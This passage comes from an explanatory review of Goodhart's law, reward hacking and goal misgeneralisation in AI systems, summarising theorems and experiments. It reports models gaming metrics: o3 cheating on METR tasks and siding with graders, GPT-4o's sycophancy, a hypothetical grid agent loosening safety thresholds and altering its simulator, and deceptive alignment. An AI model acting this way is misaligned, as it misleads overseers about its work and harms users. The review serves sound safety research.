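Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, the rewards are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, there is no conflict as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Ignoring differences in the rooms' values can also be safe or unsafe. A proxy that gives 1 for each room never conflicts with true values of 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5 together.

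The safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. With the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well, earns an average of 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. This second policy is therefore worse than the first according to the proxy but better according to the true reward.

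Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an agent can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same value) or the two are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order).

The proof is short for policies that can take the whole history into account. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never conflict and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. An agent can mix them, for example by following the best policy with a probability of 40% and the worst otherwise, and a higher percentage is better by both rewards. Now suppose some other policy is worth as much as a 30% mix by the proxy but as much as a 50% mix by the true reward. This policy is worse than the 40% mix by the proxy but better by the true reward,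 so the two rewards conflict. Every policy must therefore be worth the same mix by both rewards, which means that both give the same ranking of all policies. The result also holds for policies that respond only to the present situation, but the proof is harder.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum proxy reward. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a non-trivial, non-equivalent unhackable proxy always exists, except in a special case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. The impossibility result is more relevant to language models, because training can make small adjustments to the probabilities they use to choose words.

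But the definition is very strict. One conflict of any size makes a pair hackable, even if no agent would ever encounter it. Many conflicts involve excellent behaviour that scores badly on the proxy, which an agent optimising the proxy is unlikely to discover. As Skalse and colleagues put it, an agent will probably not solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Still, their result shows that a designer cannot make a metric safe simply by keeping the task narrow, because a narrow metric is also a proxy for everything else people care about and will almost always conflict with it somewhere.

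Even with a perfect metric, the problem remains if the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to this case, defining a model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would do better in the real world. Exploitability is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, and limiting the agent to a finite set does not guarantee safety. But an agent that plans only a limited distance ahead can avoid all but small errors of this kind.

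### Rare errors under strong selection

Whether optimisation finds a harmful conflict depends partly on the size and frequency of the metric's errors. Suppose a system writes several answers to a question and keeps the one that scores highest. Quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0. The metric measures quality perfectly except in 1 answer in 10,000, where an accidental trick unrelated to quality adds between 100 and 1,000 points. For comparison, the last column shows a metric whose errors follow the same bell curve as quality.

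| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner contains a trick | Average quality of the winner, rare large errors | Average quality of the winner, bell-curve errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 | 3.1 |

The metric with rare errors is better in every comparison up to 1,000 answers, so a developer who tested both metrics on a small scale would choose it. With 100,000 answers, the one it ranks highest is no better than an answer picked at random. Rare errors matter more when selecting from more answers, because there are more chances for an error to occur and only the most extreme score wins.

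El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between metric and goal determines whether Goodhart's law takes its weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, or its strong form, in which it is harmful. The strong form is more likely when the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

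In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They usually also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in the hope of keeping it where the scores are reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that heavy-tailed errors in the scores can make this penalty ineffective. If enormous scores are not extremely rare, a model can produce them slightly more often and gain a great deal of reward for almost no penalty, while its answers are no better on average than before. They call this outcome catastrophic, although in their theorem training only fails to improve the answers. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty can instead raise true quality without limit.

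Kwa and colleagues then examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, some made of random words and some written by a language model. They also searched for unusual texts that the larger model would overrate. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and the search found no texts with enormous rewards. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but the researchers think that real errors are probably not independent of quality and that later sources of reward could have heavier tails.

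Setting a maximum reward prevents this form of failure because it limits how much a single error can add to the score. A score that records only whether a program passes its tests has such a maximum, but a program that passes them without working correctly still gets full marks.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance when optimisation will become harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal exactly or calculate how far the metric departs from it. It concludes that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default and that developers need a limit on optimisation. The argument that developers cannot know in advance is convincing, but the conclusion is weaker, because not knowing how the errors are distributed doesn't make heavy tails likely. There is still some reason for concern, since a metric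 for a very general system leaves a great many things unconstrained. Developers can also use separate checks during optimisation to find the point where it becomes harmful, but this works only if the checks detect the harm while people can still reverse it.

### How much a designer would have to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much information about people's preferences a metric must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. The paper considers metrics that score only outcomes, not the actions that led to them.

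Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen metric will rearrange the world to suit that metric, and the result will probably be terrible for people. The researchers set a threshold between the expected results of these two robots and call anything below it catastrophic. The danger comes from competence, because an agent has to be very capable to do so much worse than the untrained robot.

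Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe metric must contain:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ attainability

Attainability is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that the agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between the safety threshold and the result of maximising a random metric, and it grows as good outcomes become rarer.

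Attainability matters because the designer writes the metric before the agent learns about its surroundings. Suppose the designer describes one excellent outcome, but only one outcome in a million is attainable. The agent probably can't produce the excellent one, so it produces the highest-ranked outcome it can. To make that outcome safe, the designer would have to put about a million safe outcomes at the top of the ranking.

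Whether this is impossible in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If true reward is 0.5 at the safety threshold and about 0.01 under a random metric, D is about 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Nobody could write that much by hand, but developers train language models on far more text, some of which is evidence of what people value. Marklund and colleagues get a much larger requirement by supposing that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

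They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent is scored on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The metric improves, but a catastrophic blackout becomes more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks after thinking of them, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

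The theorem's assumptions fit today's systems to different degrees:

| Assumption | How well it fits systems trained today |
|---|---|
| The designer fixes the metric before the agent learns about its surroundings | Partly. Developers often fix a metric for one training run, but they can change it before the next |
| The agent finds and follows the policy that maximises the metric | Poorly. Developers stop training early, and often deploy the system without further learning |
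| Knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about others | Poorly. People usually judge similar outcomes similarly, and reward models can learn this |
| Which outcomes are possible has nothing to do with which are good | Doubtfully. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves |

A second theorem relaxes the third assumption by allowing groups of outcomes with exactly the same value. Learning about one outcome then reveals the value of its whole group, but nothing about other groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed could still be enormous. They leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later work. They also acknowledge that a system that has stopped learning is not explicitly maximising a metric, though it might behave as if it were.

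They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a metric can contain about people's preferences, there is a metric within that limit and a level of optimisation at which the agent does better than one that knows nothing. They limit optimisation by penalising the agent for departing from harmless default behaviour, much as developers do with the KL penalty. The theorem requires only that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others. It doesn't guarantee a large benefit or show how to find the right level. It also assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, which rules out the unlimited errors that make the penalty fail in Kwa and colleagues' proof.

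### Metrics that are almost right

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose values are very close to people's. They assume training guarantees a certain degree of agreement, then let the agent's optimising power grow without limit. They call the agent's values catastrophic if this growth always brings the world to the worst state by human standards.

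In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Two trains are approaching and will collide if both turn.

| What the trains do | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states and still causes the crash. A junction with 20 switches would have more than a million states, and one wrong value could still cause a crash, even if the agent agreed with people about 99.9999% of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no state perfect, only complete agreement rules out catastrophic values. If people rate some states as perfect, the agent can disagree slightly more without this risk.

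They prove that in a world that varies continuously, nothing short of perfect agreement with human values is enough. They start with human values and add a spike at the worst possible state, so that the agent prefers this state to all others. They can make the spike so narrow that the agent still passes any test that samples states at random and allows some disagreement.

Cross and colleagues' third result addresses a gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which considers only metrics that ignore some attributes completely. They report that Neth (2026) criticised this limitation because a metric could instead include every attribute in a simplified form. They study metrics that increase with everything people value but make different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant agent whose metric includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction could still buy the cheapest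 ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely. A state is efficient if no attribute can improve without another getting worse. They prove that optimising such a metric can bring utility down to a given level exactly when some efficient state is that bad by human standards.

These theorems show that harmful metrics exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and note that training seems to favour simple functions. A wrong trade-off seems more likely, since people who value the same things often disagree about how much each one matters. It also seems to describe current reward models better than complete omission does, because human ratings of answers can reflect many attributes at once.

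The harm from a wrong trade-off can be modest. Suppose the village's metric gives farm water nine times the weight of drinking water, so that the robot maximises 9 ln(a) + ln(b). It stops at 9 units for the farm and 1 for drinking, where true utility is 2.20, below the best possible 3.22 but above the initial 1.61. The robot would leave the villagers as little as 0.01 units to drink only if the weighting reached 999 to 1.

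## Whether a system trained on a metric pursues that metric

Most theorems about incomplete metrics describe a system that raises its metric as far as it can. Training does not guarantee such a system, because it keeps whatever scored well, and a system can score well without pursuing the score. Evolution is the usual example. It selected for reproductive success, but it produced people who enjoy sex, love their children and use contraception, and few of them pursue reproductive success itself.

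A system that does not pursue its metric may avoid the failures of a perfect maximiser, but its designer cannot tell from the metric what the system does pursue.

### Optimised systems and optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes systems that have been optimised from systems that are themselves optimisers. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through options, such as plans, and picks those that score high by a standard stored inside it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not search for ways of doing so. Its designer did the searching, by comparing possible tools. Because being an optimiser depends on a system's internal structure, one cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is one.

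Training is an optimiser because it searches for neural network settings that raise the metric. The network it finds may only follow rules of thumb. But planning helps with many tasks, so training might also find a network that does its own searching, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser. Programmers write the metric that guides training, but not the standard by which a mesa-optimiser compares its plans.

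Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward for reaching a door. In these mazes, the agent earns the same reward whether its goal is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and some red furniture, an agent whose goal is to reach something red will navigate skilfully to the furniture instead of a door.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means matching the metric to what the designer intended, and inner alignment means matching the learned optimiser's goal to the metric. The robot that took the villagers' drinking water is an outer failure because its metric was bad. The agent that heads for red furniture is an inner failure because it learned a different goal from a good metric. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more worrying inner failure, deceptive alignment,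 in which a learned optimiser works out the metric and scores well on it only as a means to some other goal.

### What reward does to a learner

Hubinger and colleagues leave open what goal a learned optimiser would have. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that it probably would not be reward. In Turner's example, someone trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to this, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. Later the AI learns that the button produces the reward. Turner thinks it would have little reason to seize the button, because no earlier press strengthened any computation about getting the button pressed. It might avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly would turn the AI into a system that no longer put rubbish away.

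Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it need not produce systems that pursue reward, because selection just as strongly favours pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an AI gets a reward exactly when rubbish goes into the bin, an AI that pursues tidiness scores as well as one that pursues reward. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it, so we can't generally infer that a system pursues what it was selected for.

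Turner agrees with Hubinger and colleagues that the metric that shaped a system need not be its goal. Hubinger and colleagues still treat the metric as an objective that the system's own goal may or may not match. Turner thinks that reward builds habits of thought, so it should not be read as a statement of what is good. He would ask which habits a given pattern of rewards builds, rather than look for a metric that is safe to maximise.

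The argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition, but it is less secure as a prediction. Turner limits it mainly to a family of methods that directly adjust how likely a system is to take each action, and he accepts that AIXI, which calculates expected reward explicitly, would pursue reward. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner also said that he had not analysed systems that begin as language models. These systems have already been trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so they may contain computations about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen.

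The comparison with evolution is also loose. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people are born with very few of their goals and learn most of them from feedback during their lives. So although evolution shows that a system selected on a metric can pursue something else, it gives little evidence about how often this happens in neural networks.

### The coin at the end of the level

The first clear experimental demonstration came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always at the far right. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still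 dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Like Marklund and colleagues, they think competence makes a wrong goal more dangerous.

An agent that runs to the right will pick up some coins by accident, so the results need a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested four policies on levels with the coin in random places:

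| Policy | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping or ducking at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, trained with the coin at the far right | 59.13% |
| Agent that pursues both "get the coin" and "go right" | 65.42% |
| Agent retrained after a person chose "get the coin" | 71.70% |

They tested the standard agent on 50,000 levels. It beat the nearly blind policy by less than four percentage points, and its skill at avoiding monsters could explain the difference. In one recorded level, it jumps endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. The last two agents used an algorithm developed by the company Aligned AI, which generated two possible goals that fitted the original training, using unrewarded images from the new levels.

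Langosco and colleagues tested whether the standard agent had learned to go right or to head for the wall, which had always stood next to the coin. They made the wall passable, and agents went through it all 114 times they reached it, so the wall was not their destination. But the agents' critic, the part that estimates how much reward lies ahead, had learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference to them.

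In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for opening chests, which required keys. Training levels had many chests and few keys. The agents learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves. When tested in levels with many keys and few chests, they went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

None of this shows that the agents were learned optimisers. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate internal search, and a network that had only learned reflexes for moving right could behave the same way.

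### Why the training score could not tell the goals apart

On every training level, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end earned the same reward at the same moment, so more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two goals. A better metric would not have helped either, because the reward was already correct. More generally, according to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), training is ambiguous between two objectives if exactly the same policies are best for both in all the situations it covers. Which goal an agent learns then depends on the learning method, which tends to favour whichever goal is simpler or brings more frequent feedback.

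A small amount of variety in training can determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin far more often when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. Armstrong and colleagues' figures suggest that an agent that only runs right would still get the coin in more than half of those levels, so it would miss the reward in fewer than 1 in 100 training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

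This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which two goals they needed to separate. A developer training a general assistant would have to think of every plausible substitute for the intended goal, or vary the training so widely that most of those substitutes failed.

Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics questions in which the right answer was always option A. Every reward was for a correct answer, but a model could earn it either by doing the mathematics or by choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After training, it chose A on 94% of the questions,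 up from 26%. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly resisted the shortcut.

Some models still reached the right number in their written reasoning, then chose A anyway. An AI judge found this in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while a stricter check of only the final number in the reasoning found it in 19%. The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B a choice between a harmful act and honest work. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This result comes from a single prompt, but the swap shows that the model was following the letter and had no preference for harm.

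### When a system has a goal

Choosing A regardless of the question looks more like a habit than a goal, and one could say the same of the CoinRun agent's running. Hubinger and colleagues would settle the matter by looking for internal search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging by behaviour instead. Under his "intentional stance", people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict what it will do. This approach fits the functional definition of intelligence well because it does not require any particular inner process.

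MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Their simplest example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves one way or the other. They take getting the cheese as the candidate goal. For each level of success the mouse could have, they work out the most random behaviour that reaches that level and use it as a model of the mouse. This assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. The mouse's score is how much better the best of these models predicts its moves than a coin toss would.

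For a mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time, the best model also gives the right way a probability of 80%. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) − ln(0.5) = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

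The measure is best understood as the strength of the evidence for a goal. In a game with a cliff and a target area, MacDermott and colleagues found that a perfect player's score on the measure fell as they enlarged the target, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. This evidence also depends on the situations an observer has seen. When the coin is always at the far right, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would presumably predict the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when circumstances change, but they leave developing this idea to later work.

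The choice of outcomes also matters, because any system that responds predictably looks perfectly goal-directed if its "goal" is to produce the outputs it already produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on its own text would reveal little. An observer has to name some effect beyond the text, such as a change in the user's opinions, and may miss the one the model actually pursues.

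### Tests of goal-directedness in language models

A weak system may fail to reach a goal that it pursues as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from ability by asking how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

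In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had some random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. Suppose towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, and a model's towers would average 17 cm if it measured as well as it could. If its actual towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated the best average a model could achieve by testing it on measuring alone.

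Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the measure captures something stable about them.

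These models are now old, and the shortfall may have an explanation other than lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. The tests cover only goals stated in the prompt, so a model that scored low might have been pursuing some other goal well.

A successor study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also examined the model's internals. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on finding its way across grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to the model's performance, as one would expect if it was tracking the goal. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but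 left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to recover a rough map from the model. The map included the model's own position and the location of the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. A wrong turn may therefore be a sensible move based on an inaccurate map, but an observer who saw only the moves could wrongly conclude that the model was not pursuing the goal. This is a good reason to examine both a model's moves and its internal activity, although finding a map inside a model does not by itself explain why the model moves.

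### Optimisers or characters

Some researchers think that training on outcomes gradually turns today's more capable models into optimisers, and that what they optimise may be the judgement of whoever grades them. Others disagree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that shares the developers' aims. To tell the two apart, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader.

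They trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, the preferences are the other way round. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. They did this with an early and a late version from the same course of reinforcement learning:

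| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The tendency to side with the grader also trended upwards during training across 14 coding tests, though more strongly on some than others. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to strengthen this tendency, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well almost everywhere.

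This behaviour is closer to pursuing reward than one would expect from Turner's argument, though following a grader's preferences is different from seizing the reward button. The experiment does not show that the model valued approval for its own sake, since approval could be a means to something else. The versions tested were also intermediate ones that had received no safety training, so the results are better evidence of what reinforcement learning can produce than of what the models people use are like.

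The other view is that models are shaped mainly by human writing and by the character their developers train into them. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into the internal structure of its models, expressed this view at the Vatican in May 2026, in *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*. He said that models are "not the cold, calculating robots we were promised" but are "made from us, from our words". He compared creating a model to bringing a fictional character to life, and said that choosing the character is a question for religion and philosophy as well as computer science.

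Olah was describing models to a general audience, and he offered no experiment to test his view against the alternative. His view does explain some behaviour that rewards explain poorly. GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing by picking up a useless key, but keys nearly always matter in stories and games, and the model may have learned that from people. The view is not especially reassuring, because learning from human writing does not guarantee good values, and developers shape a model's character partly by training it on metrics.

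The two views may describe the same model in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that in ordinary conversation a model could rely on a general sense of what satisfies people, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. They report that early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check.

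Whichever view is right, a system can be misaligned without pursuing its metric. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin and lost the reward, so pursuit of reward cannot explain its mistake. Langosco and colleagues point out that a system with a badly chosen metric does the wrong thing but scores well, whereas a system that has learned the wrong goal does the wrong thing and also scores badly. Improving the metric helps only in the first case. A developer who could prove that a model did not pursue reward would still have to find out what it had learned to pursue.

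## What has been measured in trained and deployed systems

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 OpenAI paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured how far a language model can be optimised for an imperfect metric before its answers get worse. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising, but the large model's score peaked and then fell. A formula fitted to results from picking the highest-scoring of up to 1,000 answers also held for up to 60,000. The experiment's main limitation is that the researchers measured quality with a program rather than human ratings, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people would have thought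 of the answers.

More feedback helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a much larger reference model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable improvement in quality is roughly proportional to:

√(K or log M, whichever is smaller)

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the language model's KL divergence from its original behaviour. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation brings little real gain and may do harm. Increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles log M but raises the ceiling by only about 41%. This suggests developers should decide how hard to optimise based on how much feedback they have.

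*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. The reward rose during training, while the proportion of 320 test questions that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell because the model mostly stopped answering. The proportion of its responses that contained a clear yes or no in the required format fell from 90% to 11%, and the answers it still gave were right at least as often as before. The reward favoured responses longer than the length limit allowed, so the model may have run out of room before it reached an answer.

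### Engagement and approval

Social media companies can't observe what their users value, but they can count what users share, reply to and linger over, and they have optimised these imperfect metrics in products with millions of users. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking posts by predicted engagement gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected, for each person, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

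The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with date order, in standard deviations. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and one of 0.5 is medium.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
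| Readers' happiness | +0.12 |
| How much users wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| How much users wanted to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increases the time people spend on the platform, so the algorithm was doing well by that metric.

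Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of about 20 collected for that user. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, mostly because it left out tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. What people say they want is therefore also a proxy, and optimising it might mainly show them views they already hold. A modified version chose the less hostile tweets when users wanted several equally, which removed much of the hostility without adding more tweets from the user's own side.

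The study covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. It also doesn't show lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months. But neither study could test whether ranking by engagement gradually changes what people choose to write.

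A chatbot can seek approval more directly, by agreeing with each user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please people even when this was bad for them. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

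*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that a GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Users' approval is useful evidence of a good answer, but in this case it apparently counted for too much.

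The checks before release had the same weakness. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as people often like flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over concerns even when its metrics do not capture them. This account comes from OpenAI's own early assessment, which does not quantify how much each change contributed.

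Some side effects of a bad metric are harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reports that several ChatGPT models began mentioning goblins unusually often. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a nerdy personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of the resulting text, which made the habit worse.

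### Models that cheat on tests

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that exaggerate features a metric happens to favour, such as length or flattery, from systems that tamper with the tests, tools or records that produce the score. The Twitter algorithm and GPT-4o could raise their metrics in the first way without any plan to do so, while a coding agent can study how a test works and interfere with it.

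In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, including every run of one task. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because it could see the whole scoring program.

Misunderstanding cannot explain all of this. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero reprints the results:

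| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, the difference between 70% and 80% is only two runs, so none of these instructions clearly helped. A small replication of the experiment, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found cheating in all ten runs. Clearer instructions made no difference either, but "a more situational instruction" reduced it to three runs in ten. So the wording can matter, but a plain request to be honest may not be enough.

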